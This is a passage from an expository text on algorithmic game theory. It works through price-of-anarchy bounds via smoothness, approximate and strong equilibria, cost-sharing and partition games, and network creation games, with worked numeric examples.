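|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| B | B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With one multiplier, the third and fourth rows require

3r − 4z ≥ 3 and 3r + 2z ≥ 8.

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 9r ≥ 19, so r is at least 19/9, or about 2.11. Setting z = 5/6 attains this value and satisfies the other two inequalities. The worst distribution always puts the heavy job on B, and puts the light job on B with probability 2/3 and on A with probability 1/3. The heavy job's average regret is 1 hour and the light job's is −1 hour, so the total is zero.

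With separate multipliers z_1 for the heavy job and z_2 for the light one, the first, third and fourth rows require

3r + 2z_2 ≥ 6, 3r − z_1 − 3z_2 ≥ 3 and 3r + 2z_1 ≥ 8.

Adding three times the first inequality, twice the second and the third cancels both multipliers and leaves 18r ≥ 32. The bound improves to 16/9, or about 1.78, with z_1 = 4/3 and z_2 = 1/3. Nadav and Roughgarden give 16/9 and 49/30 for the two bounds, but if the social cost is the plain sum of the two times, the inequality fails with their multipliers when both jobs are on B. Their conclusion that separate multipliers give a better bound still holds.

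The other way of splitting the jobs also takes 3 hours, so it could serve as s*. The two bounds would then be 41/21 and 61/33, or about 1.95 and 1.85. Using all the fixed deviations, rather than only those to one optimal profile, lowers the bound to 73/45, or about 1.62. This is the exact worst case for coarse correlated equilibria, and it is attained by a mixed equilibrium in which the heavy job chooses A with probability 3/5 and the light one with probability 2/3. Both pure equilibria put the jobs on different machines, which is optimal.

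The gap between the bounds with one multiplier and with two can be arbitrarily large. Suppose machine B took 100 hours instead of 4 for a load of 3. The light job would then lose 99 hours by joining the heavy job on B, and in the sum this loss offsets a large regret for the heavy job. The bound with one multiplier rises to about 34, while the bound with separate multipliers is at most 2.

### Tolerant players and firm preferences

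The summed inequality can also hold with some error, or with room to spare. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, C_i(s) ≤ (1 + ε) · C_i(s*_i, s_-i) for every player. Adding over players and applying smoothness gives

C(s) ≤ (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)) · C(s*),

provided that μ(1 + ε) is less than 1. For affine congestion games, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 turn this into 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). A tolerance of 1% therefore raises the guarantee only from 2.5 to about 2.54. The bound extends to approximate versions of coarse correlated equilibria, for the same reason as before.

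For larger tolerances, other parameters give better bounds. Affine congestion games are also (11/5, 1/5)-smooth, because 11y² − 5yz − 5y + z² is never negative for nonnegative integers y and z. The resulting bound is 11(1 + ε)/(4 − ε), which is lower than the standard one once ε exceeds 1/3. At ε = 1 it is about 7.3, whereas the standard parameters give 10, and they give no bound from ε = 2 onward. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, derived almost tight bounds as a function of ε, both for individual drivers and for continuous traffic. They also measured how much the best equilibrium improves when players become more tolerant.

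In payoff games, if each player receives at least 1 − ε times what it could get by switching, welfare is at least (1 − ε)λ/(1 + μ(1 − ε)) of the optimum. In valid utility games, a tolerance of ε = 10% lowers this guarantee from 50% to about 47%.

If players would lose by switching, the bound improves. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, define the stability margin S as the total amount that players would lose by switching alone to s*_i, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. The mixed sum is then (1 + S) · C(s) instead of merely at least C(s), so smoothness gives

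C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ + S) · C(s*).

They credit this formula to earlier work by Seaton and Brown. For affine congestion games it equals 5/(2 + 3S) until it reaches 1 at S = 1. For cubic costs, Hill and colleagues use a linear program to get sharper bounds at some values of S. The program also covers roads with tolls.

A variant of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's three-player example attains both affine formulas. Number the players 1 to 3, and let the roads be u_1, u_2, u_3 and v_1, v_2, v_3. With x users, each u road takes ax hours and each v road takes bx hours. In the optimum, player i uses u_i and v_i alone. In the bad profile, player i uses u_{i+1} (with u_4 meaning u_1) and both v roads other than v_i. Each player i then spends a + 4b hours, and would spend 2a + 3b hours after switching alone to u_i and v_i.

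| a | b | Cost per player | Cost after switching alone | Optimal cost per player | Ratio to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.9 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.14 |

In the first row, players tolerate a cost 10% higher than necessary. In the last row, each player would lose half an hour by switching, so S = 1/9. Both ratios match the formulas exactly.

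Only the middle row reaches 5/2 at an exact equilibrium, and there every player is indifferent, as in every affine congestion game that attains the worst case. A ratio of 5/2 requires S = 0, and at an equilibrium no player's loss from switching is negative, so the losses add up to zero only if each is zero. Hill and colleagues proved that players are also indifferent in the worst cases with tolls. Their proof uses a separate multiplier for each player and shows that all the multipliers must be positive. If only one player uses a road, and only at the equilibrium, no other player's inequality involves that road's cost, so this player's inequality must have a positive multiplier to account for it. By duality, an inequality with a positive multiplier holds with equality in the worst case.

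Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare and easy to escape. Piliouras and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying how players learn. In the middle row, one player can move to its optimal route without increasing its travel time, and each of the others then saves 2 hours by doing the same. Piliouras and colleagues proved that learning that steadily lowers the potential function never ends at this bad equilibrium if every player starts with some chance of taking either route.

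Equilibria that are nearly as bad can be more robust. In the last row, each player still prefers the bad route as long as the other two players' chances of taking their optimal routes add up to less than about 24%. In general, a threshold of t gives a ratio of (5 − 3t)/2. The worst-case figure therefore overstates the risk for players who experiment a lot, but groups already using the bad routes could stay on them, at a ratio well above 2.

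### Outcomes that pass the bound

Piliouras and colleagues also object to treating every outcome within the cost bound as nearly optimal. Suppose N players each choose one of two identical machines, and each machine takes as many hours as it has users. If all N choose the same machine, each needs N hours and the total is N². An even split has a total of N²/2, so the ratio is 2, which is within the bound of 5/2. Yet any player could choose by tossing a coin and need only (N + 1)/2 hours on average, whatever the others did. With ten players, each needs 10 hours but could have averaged 5.5.

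The extension theorem bounds the cost of outcomes without regret but does not claim that every outcome within the bound is free of regret, so this crowded outcome is not a counterexample. With ten players, the mixed sum is 5 · 10 + 5 · 1 = 55, below the actual total of 100, so the summed inequality fails. A coarse correlated equilibrium also cannot leave a player worse off than that player could guarantee itself alone, because the player would gain by committing to one of its strategies.

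The larger set of distributions in Nadav and Roughgarden's theorem lacks this protection. In the worst distribution for the two jobs with one multiplier, the heavy job takes 10/3 hours on average, although it would never need more than 3 hours if it always chose machine A. The distribution still satisfies the summed inequality because the light job does well enough to offset the heavy job's loss.

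Players with no regret can still use strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some particular alternative whatever the other players do. Piliouras and colleagues proved that in some congestion games and valid utility games, specially chosen no-regret rules lead all players to use such strategies in every round. For example, suppose two drivers choose between two narrow roads, each of which takes 1 hour alone or 2 hours shared, and each driver can also make a pointless stop that takes 0.1 hours. Every day they take different roads, swap roads the next day, and always make the stop, so each needs 1.1 hours per day. Skipping the stop would save time, but regret only compares their play with repeating one fixed strategy. A driver who stuck to one road without stopping would share it every other day and need 1.5 hours on average. The drivers therefore have no regret,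 and their total time is only 10% above the optimum. The bound on total travel time holds here, but it does not show that the drivers are behaving sensibly.

Finally, the guarantee depends on how costs are measured. The bound of 5/2 requires a_e and b_e to be nonnegative, and Piliouras and colleagues show that positive, increasing costs are not enough. Suppose a road takes 1 minute for one driver and 100 minutes each for two, so its cost with x drivers is 99x − 98. If two drivers each choose between two such roads by tossing a coin, they are in a mixed equilibrium and average 50.5 minutes each, compared with 1 minute in the optimum. Adding 98 minutes to every trip would make b_e zero and lower the ratio to about 1.5, without changing any driver's incentives.

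## Potential functions and coalitions: what the sum leaves out

The summation argument applies to every equilibrium, so its guarantee can't be better than the worst one. Many games also have good equilibria, which players may be able to reach if someone proposes a starting point or if they can talk to each other. A potential function bounds the best equilibrium with a single inequality rather than one per player. If players can also deviate in groups, another argument again uses one inequality per player but adds up differences in potential.

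### Sharing the cost of a network

Suppose n players each need a path between two points of a network. Link e costs c_e to build, and its x_e users split the cost equally, so player i pays the sum of c_e/x_e over the links of its path. The social cost C(s) is the total cost of the links in use. This is a congestion game in which each additional user of a link lowers the other users' shares.

At an equilibrium s, player i could switch alone to its optimal path s*_i and would pay at most the full price of every link on it. Adding over players counts each link of the optimal network once for every player who uses it there, which is at most n times:

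C(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≤ Σ_e x*_e c_e ≤ n · C(s*).

*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues) gives an example that attains this bound. All n players want to get from the same start to the same destination, and they can use either of two parallel links, which cost n and 1. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone would also pay 1. The total cost is then n, while the optimum is 1.

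For the best equilibrium they use Rosenthal's potential, which is

Φ(s) = Σ_e c_e (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x_e).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H_m for m = x_e. Harmonic numbers grow slowly: H_10 is about 2.9 and H_100 about 5.2. Every link in use contributes at least c_e and at most H_n · c_e to Φ, so if s minimises Φ,

C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H_n · C(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most H_n. The lecture slides *Network Formation Games* state the general rule that if C(s)/A ≤ Φ(s) ≤ B · C(s) for every profile s, the price of stability is at most A · B. In the two-link example, Φ is n · H_n when everyone takes the expensive link and H_n when everyone takes the cheap link. Both profiles are equilibria, but only the second satisfies Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*).

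The proof works for any equilibrium with Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*), even one that doesn't minimise Φ. Players reach such an equilibrium if they start from the optimal network and switch one at a time, each only to save money. A network designer could therefore propose the optimum and let players switch from there. This process can be very slow, though, and Anshelevich and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost.

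They also show how a cheap network can unravel. All players start at the same place, player i has a private path of cost 1/i, and everyone can use a common path that costs slightly more than 1. With four players and a common path of cost 1.02, the players leave it one by one:

| Players on the common path | Each one's share | Private path of the next to leave | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
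| 4 | 0.255 | 0.250 | 1.020 | 2.125 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 1.270 | 2.120 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 1.603 | 2.113 |
| 1 | 1.020 | 1.000 | 2.103 | 2.103 |
| 0 | – | – | 2.083 | 2.083 |

The potential barely changes, while the total cost doubles. The last row is the only equilibrium. With n players, its total cost is H_n, so the price of stability approaches H_n as the cost of the common path approaches 1.

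This example needs one-way links. The common path leads to a hub with free links to the players' destinations. If those links worked in both directions, everyone could take player n's private path and reach their own destination through the hub, for a total of only 1/n. For undirected networks, the worst example that *Network Formation Games* lists has a ratio of about 2.245, while the upper bound for general networks still grows like a harmonic number. A constant bound holds if every node is a player and all players connect to the same terminal.

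The method also depends on equal shares. If players pay in proportion to their traffic, this potential function no longer tracks their incentives, and Anshelevich and colleagues give examples where even the best equilibrium costs on the order of n times the optimum.

### Using both inequalities at once

In a congestion game with affine costs a_e x + b_e, the potential is

Φ(s) = Σ_e (a_e x_e(x_e + 1)/2 + b_e x_e).

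Since loads are whole numbers, x_e(x_e + 1)/2 lies between x_e²/2 and x_e², so Φ is at least half the social cost and at most all of it. The price of stability is therefore at most 2, while the price of anarchy is 5/2. In the three-junction network that attains 5/2, Φ is 8 at the bad equilibrium and 4 at the optimum, so the bad equilibrium violates the potential inequality.

A minimiser of the potential is also an equilibrium, so the summed conditions hold there as well. Write x and y for the loads of a resource in s and s*, and leave out the index e. Doubling Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) and rearranging gives one bound on C(s), and the sum gives another:

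C(s) ≤ Σ (a(y² + y − x) + b(2y − x)),

C(s) ≤ Σ (a·y(x + 1) + b·y).

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, added the two in equal parts and lowered the bound from 2 to 1.6. Equal parts turn out not to be the best mixture. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010), in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, gave the potential inequality a weight of γ = 2√3 − 3, about 0.464, and the summed inequality the remaining 0.536. The terms with a then add up to

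(1 − γ)xy + y − γx + γy² ≤ (2 − √3)² x² + (1 + γ) y².

To check this, subtract the left-hand side from the right. If y = 0, what remains is (2 − √3)²x² + γx, which is never negative. If y = 1, it is (2 − √3)² · x(x − 1), which is never negative for a whole number x. If y is 2 or more, it is a square plus (√3 − 1)y − 3/4, which is positive. The terms with b are at most (1 + γ)by, so

C(s) ≤ (2 − √3)² · C(s) + (1 + γ) · C(s*).

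Solving for C(s) gives a ratio of (1 + γ)/(1 − (2 − √3)²) = 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already found games that approach this value. One of these games has four players and four shared roads, numbered to match the players, and each shared road takes as many hours as it has users. Player i can take either the three roads numbered for the other players, or road i followed by a private road that takes 5 hours. If t of the other three players choose their three-road option, player i needs 6 + t hours with either choice. Each player therefore needs 6 hours if everyone chooses the private roads and 9 hours if everyone chooses the three-road option.

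If the private roads were made very slightly slower, the three-road option would be better for each player whatever the others did, so total travel time in the only equilibrium would be almost exactly 3/2 of the optimum. A mediator could not help, because no advice would make the slower route worthwhile. In larger games of the family, the ratio approaches 1 + 1/√3.

### Players who can move together

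On the two parallel links, all n players could move to the cheap one together, and each would pay 1/n instead of 1. The bad profile is a Nash equilibrium only because the definition considers deviations by one player at a time. A strong equilibrium is a profile in which no coalition can deviate jointly and make all its members better off. The strong price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst strong equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost. In *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007) proved that this ratio is at most H_n for fair cost sharing, the same as the bound for the best Nash equilibrium.

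The proof puts the players in a particular order. Let s be a strong equilibrium. If all n players moved to the optimum s* together, at least one of them would not gain. Label one such player 1. If the others moved to s* without player 1, at least one of them would not gain. Label one such player 2, and continue until everyone has a number. Player i then does not gain when players i, ..., n move to s* and players 1, ..., i − 1 keep their strategies in s.

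The players who stay can only reduce player i's bill, by sharing some of its links. So C_i(s) is at most what player i would pay in s* if players i, ..., n were the only ones in the network. This amount is exactly how much the potential rises when player i joins players i + 1, ..., n. Adding over all players makes the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

C(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H_n · C(s*).

As in the ordinary sum, there is one inequality per player. But player i now moves to the optimal path with n − i others, who share its cost, whereas in the ordinary sum player i might have to pay for the whole path.

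The unravelled network shows that allowing coalitions to deviate does not improve the H_n bound in general. Suppose j players return to the common path together. Each would pay slightly more than 1/j, but the highest-numbered player among them is player j or later, whose private path costs at most 1/j. That player would refuse to join, so the expensive equilibrium is strong.

Some games have no strong equilibrium, so the bound does not apply to them. Epstein and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 needs link c and player 2 needs link b, each of which costs 3. Player 1 must also either buy a separate link that costs 2 or use b together with an extra link that costs 1. Player 2 has the same choice with c. Sharing b and buying the extra link would cost 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so player 1 buys the separate link. Player 2 does the same, and each pays 3 + 2 = 5. This equilibrium is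 not strong, because each would pay only 4 if both shared. But sharing is not an equilibrium either, since a player who switched to the separate link would pay 3.5. If all players have the same start and destination, strong equilibria always exist and are optimal.

Coalitions can also rule out a good equilibrium. In the four-player example with the common path, suppose we replace the private paths of players 3 and 4 with one path of cost 0.5 that only those two can use. Sharing the common path is now a Nash equilibrium, because player 3 or 4 would pay 0.5 after leaving alone. If they leave together, each pays 0.25 instead of 0.255, and then the other two also leave. The only strong equilibrium costs 2, although the optimum, which costs 1.02, is a Nash equilibrium.

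### Partition games with coalitions

In games where players choose groups to match or differ from their neighbours, the ordering argument gives a guarantee even where the ordinary sum gives none. Call an edge satisfied if its two players are in the same group and want to match, or in different groups and want to differ. Both players on a satisfied edge receive its weight, so the total weight of satisfied edges is half the welfare. This total is also an exact potential, because a player who moves affects only its own edges. Feldman and Friedler use this potential, Φ = W/2, for all games of this kind.

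Order the players as before, and let p_i be the profile in which players i, ..., n have moved to s* and the others are still at s. Then p_1 is s*, and p_{n+1} is s. The profiles p_i and p_{i+1} differ only in player i's group, so the difference between player i's payoffs in them is a difference in potential. Adding the n inequalities Π_i(s) ≥ Π_i(p_i) therefore gives

W(s) ≥ Φ(s*) − Φ(s) + Σ_i Π_i(p_{i+1}).

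In p_{i+1}, player i and all earlier players still play s, so player i receives at least the total weight of its satisfied edges to earlier players. Each satisfied edge is counted once, for the later of its two players, so these weights add up to Φ(s) and cancel the negative term. This leaves W(s) ≥ Φ(s*) = W(s*)/2.

This proof does not require every group to be open to every player. For example, the two friends with different regional phone providers would both gain by moving together to the provider that serves both regions, so their zero-welfare equilibrium is not strong.

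When all k groups are open to everyone, we can again rename the groups of s* at random. Only players whose group in the renamed optimum differs from their group in s need to move. Ordering just these players, the same steps give

(payoffs in s of players who move) ≥ Φ(s*) − (weight of satisfied edges in s between players who stay).

Each player moves with probability (k − 1)/k, so the left-hand side averages 2(k − 1)/k · Φ(s). Now suppose the players want to match. Two players joined by a satisfied edge can both stay only if s* also puts them together and the renaming gives that group the right name, which has probability 1/k. The last term therefore averages at most Φ(s)/k, and rearranging gives

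W(s) ≥ k/(2k − 1) · W(s*).

With two groups, this fraction is 2/3. It is the same for max-cut, where players want to differ, because the probability that both ends of a satisfied edge stay is again at most 1/2.

| Game | Guarantee at Nash equilibria | Guarantee at strong equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Max-cut | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Matching, k open groups | 1/k | k/(2k − 1) |
| Matching, restricted groups | 0 | 1/2 |

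A line of 2k players shows that the middle row is exact. Suppose each player wants to match their neighbours, and the first two players are in one group, the next two in another, and so on. This satisfies k of the 2k − 1 edges. The players at the two ends already match their only neighbour, so they can't gain, and anyone else gains only by matching both neighbours. For a block of neighbours to all gain, they would need to match the players just outside the block on either side, but those two are in different groups, so the arrangement is a strong equilibrium. For k = 2, moving every second player to the other group gives an example for max-cut. As k grows, the fraction of satisfied edges, k/(2k − 1), falls towards 1/2, so no better guarantee is possible for restricted groups of any number.

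With three or more groups, the exact value for players who want to differ was still open when Feldman and Friedler wrote. For three groups, they prove a guarantee of 8/11, about 73%, compared with 67% at Nash equilibria. The worst known example has 80%. They also found an error in an earlier paper's proof of a guarantee matching that example, and its authors confirmed the error.

### Doing without diminishing returns

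Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, turned the ordering argument into a general condition. A payoff game is (λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth if, for an optimal profile s*,

Σ_i Π_i(p_i) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s)

for every profile s and every order of the players. Every strong equilibrium then has at least λ/(1 + μ) of the maximum welfare.

This condition can hold where ordinary smoothness fails. Vetta's proof for firms that open shops needed diminishing returns to link the separate deviations into a chain, but joint deviations already form one. Suppose each player receives at least its marginal contribution, and no player lowers welfare by taking part. Player i's payoff in p_i is then at least W(p_i) minus the welfare without player i, and that welfare is at most W(p_{i+1}), where player i takes part with its strategy in s. So

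Σ_i Π_i(p_i) ≥ Σ_i (W(p_i) − W(p_{i+1})) = W(s*) − W(s).

Every strong equilibrium therefore has at least half the maximum welfare, even if players' contributions depend heavily on each other.

As an example of such dependence, suppose four people A, B, C and D stand in a line, and each pair of neighbours has a joint project whose value they split equally. The projects of A with B and of C with D are worth 1 regardless of effort. The project of B with C is worth 98 if both devote all their effort to it, and nothing otherwise. If B and C put their effort into the small projects, neither gains by switching alone, and the total is 2 out of a possible 100. Making the middle project more valuable can make this fraction arbitrarily small. But B and C would both gain by switching together, so the equilibrium is not strong. Bachrach and colleagues prove that strong equilibria in such games have at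 least 1/3 of the maximum welfare, or 1/2 if more effort always makes a project more valuable.

The ordering argument also extends to randomised outcomes that no coalition wants to leave, but some games have no such outcome. No learning rule can therefore reach one in every game, whereas simple rules lead single players to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Bachrach and colleagues instead study a process that need not settle down. At each step, a coalition is chosen at random, with small ones more likely, and its members switch to the strategies that maximise their total payoff. They prove that average welfare in the long run is at least λ/(H_n + μ) of the optimum. For ten players and λ = μ = 1, this is about 25%, half of what a strong equilibrium would guarantee. The process assumes that members can compensate each other, since maximising their total payoff may leave some of them worse off.

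### How large the coalitions must be

A strong equilibrium has to withstand every coalition, including one of all n players, but large groups are hard to coordinate. If only coalitions of up to q players can form, the guarantee for fair cost sharing improves gradually as q grows. Epstein and colleagues show that the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is at least n/q and at most (n/q) · H_q. For the lower bound, suppose two parallel links cost n/q and 1. If all n players use the expensive link, each pays 1/q. A coalition of q players moving to the cheap link would also pay 1/q each, so they gain nothing by moving. With 100 players and coalitions of up to ten, the worst equilibrium therefore costs between 10 and about 29 times the optimum. Allowing coalitions of any size would reduce this to about 5 times.

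In partition games, small coalitions may achieve very little. With n players and coalitions of up to q, let z = (q − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0 when players act alone and 1 when everyone can cooperate. Feldman and Friedler prove that welfare is at least z/2 of the optimum with restricted groups and 2/(4 − z) for max-cut. With 101 players and coalitions of up to 11, these bounds are 5% and about 51%. Feldman and Friedler also show that the worst case for max-cut stays at about 1/2 for large n even if q grows almost as fast as n, for example like n^0.99.

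Coalitions help even when players have no conflicting interests. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) considers altruistic drivers, each of whom wants to minimise everyone's total travel time. The social cost is then an exact potential, and the optimum is a strong equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Yet with affine delays the price of anarchy is 3, worse than the 5/2 for selfish drivers.

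The sum gives this bound too. A driver who switches adds a(2x + 1) + b to total travel time on each road it joins and removes a(2x − 1) + b on each road it leaves. No altruist can reduce the total alone, so

Σ (a(x(2x − 1) − y(2x + 1)) + b(x − y)) ≤ 0.

For whole numbers x and y, x² is at most 3y² + x(2x − 1) − y(2x + 1), so C(s) ≤ 3 · C(s*). An equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome because it only has to be a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it. Redesigning the drivers' individual objectives can lower the guaranteed ratio only to about 2.012. Ferguson and colleagues use linear programs to bound the ratio for coalitions of each size. In every class of delays they computed, the guarantee improves as coalitions grow.

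Other games have an abrupt threshold. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies households that buy surplus electricity, store it in batteries and sell it later, at prices known in advance. The game has T time steps, and a penalty deters trades that do not help deliver power. Welfare is the amount of electricity that reaches someone who needs it, not the owners' total profit.

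Suppose there are four time steps and three houses in a row. House 1 has a unit of surplus power in step 1, and house 3 needs it in step 4. The line from house 1 to house 2 works only in step 2, and the line from house 2 to house 3 only in step 3, so each house must store the power for one step. If nobody else trades, one or two owners acting together can't complete the delivery and would only incur the penalty, so doing nothing is an equilibrium with zero welfare. With T steps, the same construction needs T − 1 batteries, so allowing coalitions of up to T − 2 owners doesn't guarantee any welfare, whatever the prices.

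If T − 1 owners can cooperate and prices rise over time, every equilibrium delivers at least 1/T of the optimum. An extra delivery that leaves existing storage alone passes through at most T − 1 batteries, and all their owners would profit from it, so no such delivery remains possible at equilibrium. Any further improvement must displace power already in storage. If the equilibrium delivers f units, its batteries store at most (T − 1)f units in total, counting each time step separately. The improvement is therefore at most (T − 1)f, and the optimum is at most Tf.

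Rising prices are essential here, because if prices never change, nobody earns anything from trading and no coalition has a reason to start. Even with rising prices and full cooperation, the guarantee cannot be much better than 1/T. Suppose there is one household, with one unit of surplus in every odd hour of the day and a need for one unit in every even hour, and a battery that holds one unit. Storing each unit for an hour would deliver 12 units, but the battery's owner earns most by filling it in the first hour and selling in the last, which delivers only 1 unit. Since the owner is the only player in the game, no coalition can earn more.

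## Network formation: when the optimal strategy does not fit the equilibrium

In the cost-sharing games, players wanted to connect two points cheaply and did not mind a long path. But people also pay for links to shorten paths, and in 2003 Alex Fabrikant, Ankur Luthra, Elitza Maneva, Christos Papadimitriou and Scott Shenker proposed a simple game about this trade-off, with the growth of the Internet in mind. Smoothness fails completely in this game. Adding up the equilibrium conditions for different deviations still works, but it bounds only part of the cost.

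### Buying links

The n players are the nodes of a network that they have yet to build. Player i's strategy s_i is a set of other players, and player i pays a price α > 0 for a link to each of them. Everyone can use every link, in both directions, whoever bought it. Let d(i, j) be the number of links on a shortest path between i and j, or infinity if there is no path. Player i's cost is

C_i(s) = α|s_i| + Dist(i), where Dist(i) = Σ_j d(i, j).

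To find the optimum, suppose the players buy m different links. Of the n(n − 1) distances in the social cost, 2m are equal to 1 and the others are at least 2, so

C(s) ≥ αm + 2m + 2(n(n − 1) − 2m) = 2n(n − 1) + (α − 2)m.

Any network in which all distances are at most 2 attains this bound. The complete network is optimal if α is below 2, because more links are then better, and a star is optimal if α is above 2, at a cost of α(n − 1) + 2(n − 1)². The lecture slides *Local Connection Game* (2024) give this argument and show that a star is an equilibrium whenever α ≥ 1, because a player who buys k more links pays αk and saves at most k. The price of stability is therefore 1 for α ≥ 2. For α below 1, the complete network is the only equilibrium network. Mantis (2014) explains in *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game* that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for α between 1 and 2; the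 difficult cases start at α = 2.

Four players are enough to show why smoothness fails. Put player 1 at the centre of a star. In s, player 1 buys all three links. In s*, each of the other three buys a link to player 1. Both profiles are equilibria and produce the same optimal network, at a cost of 3α + 18. But if player 1 alone switches to s*_1, it buys nothing, and since nobody else is buying links either, the whole network disappears. The mixed sum Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i) is infinite, and smoothness would require

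∞ ≤ λ(3α + 18) + μ(3α + 18).

No finite λ and μ satisfy this, and another choice of s* would not help. For any optimal star s*, let s be the same star with the other end paying for each link. At least one player would then cut itself off by switching to s*_i. If the penalty for being cut off were large but finite, the constants would grow with it. This happens because s*_i lists only the links that player i pays for, which is a sensible choice only if the others build the rest of s*.

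### Deviations read off the equilibrium network

We can fix this by constructing the deviations from s itself. For any player v0, the equilibrium network contains a shortest-path tree: n − 1 links that include a shortest path from v0 to every other player. Each other player v could keep its own links that are in the tree, drop the rest and buy one link to v0.

After this change all the tree links still exist, because v has kept its own and nobody else has moved. So v can reach any player w by going to v0 and then following the tree, in at most 1 + d(v0, w) steps. If v had bought t_v of the tree links, the equilibrium condition gives

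C_v(s) ≤ α(t_v + 1) + (n − 1) + Dist(v0).

Player v0 could simply drop any links outside the tree without lengthening its own paths, so its cost is at most α·t_v0 + Dist(v0). No link has two buyers at an equilibrium, as *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (2017) notes, so the numbers t_v add up to n − 1. Adding all n inequalities gives

C(s) ≤ 2α(n − 1) + n · Dist(v0) + (n − 1)².

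Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues state exactly this bound in *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (2012). They credit it to a proof by Albers, Eilts and colleagues in *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game* (2014), whose conference version appeared in 2006.

A ring of five players, each of whom buys the link to the next, illustrates the bound. The ring is an equilibrium for α between 1 and 4, because dropping a link would save α but raise the player's total distance from 6 to 10, while adding a link would cost α and reduce that distance by only 1. At α = 4 the ring costs 50 and the star costs 48. A shortest-path tree contains four of the ring's five links, so only one player would have to drop a link in the deviations. The summed bound is 32 + 30 + 16 = 78.

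If nobody is more than d steps from v0, then Dist(v0) is at most (n − 1)d. The optimum costs at least α(n − 1) + n(n − 1), so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is at most d + 1. What remains is to bound d, and the sum cannot do that. To see why, average the summed bound over all n choices of v0. The average of n · Dist(v0) is the total of all players' distances, which is also part of C(s), so the distances cancel and leave

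α · (number of links) ≤ 2α(n − 1) + (n − 1)².

The sum therefore limits how many links the players buy, but not how far apart they are. A ring of 100 players with α = 10 costs 251,000, about twelve times as much as a star, yet it satisfies the summed bound, which is about 261,800 for every choice of v0. This ring is not an equilibrium, since a link straight across it would reduce its buyer's total distance to the other players by about 1,200 steps. The bound does not reflect that reduction because it is calculated as if each player reached everyone through v0.

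### Players who learn

The extension theorem needs a deviation that does not depend on s. In this game, player v has to know which of its links are in the tree, and that depends on what everyone else has bought. So the proof does not cover coarse correlated equilibria, and an example shows that they can be much worse than pure equilibria.

Suppose the players rebuild the network every day. On ordinary days, every player buys links to all the others, so every link has two buyers. On rare special days, one player, chosen in turn, buys links to all the others, who buy nothing. Anyone who committed to fewer than n − 1 links would be cut off from somebody on their own special day, at infinite cost. Committing to all n − 1 links is no cheaper than following the pattern. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is also a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to buy every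 link cannot tell whether the others were told the same.

With ten players and α = 100, an ordinary day costs 9,090 and a star costs 1,062. The ratio is close to 8.6 if special days are rare, and it approaches n as α grows. No pure equilibrium at this price costs more than four times the optimum, as shown below. The example also works if being cut off carries a finite penalty instead of an infinite cost, as long as the penalty outweighs the savings on ordinary days.

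### Bounding the distances

At a pure equilibrium, we can bound distances by considering one player and one new link at a time. Take two players u and v whose distance is 2k or 2k + 1. If u bought a link to v, then v would be 1 step away instead of at least 2k, the next player back along the path would be 2 steps away instead of at least 2k − 1, and so on. Over the last k players on the path, u would save at least

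(2k − 1) + (2k − 3) + ... + 1 = k².

Since u has not bought the link, k² ≤ α. So no two players are more than 2√α + 1 steps apart, and the price of anarchy is at most 2√α + 2, which is 22 for α = 100. Fabrikant and co-authors proved a bound of this order in their original paper.

This argument counts only the players on a single path, but u would also come closer to everyone else near v. Demaine and colleagues used this to prove that the ratio is at most 6 if α < √(n/2). They first show that every player u has more than n/(2α) players within two steps. Suppose at least half of all players are more than two steps from u, since otherwise the claim already holds. For each of them, pick a shortest path to u and let w be the player on it exactly two steps from u. A link from u to w would save at least one step to everyone whose path runs through w, so at most α of these paths can run through any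 one w. Counting u itself, more than n/(2α) players must then be within two steps of u.

Suppose some player v is six or more steps from u. A link from v to u would bring v closer to everyone within two steps of u, so at most α players can be that close to u. But there are more than n/(2α) such players, so α² > n/2, which contradicts the assumption. All distances are therefore at most 5.

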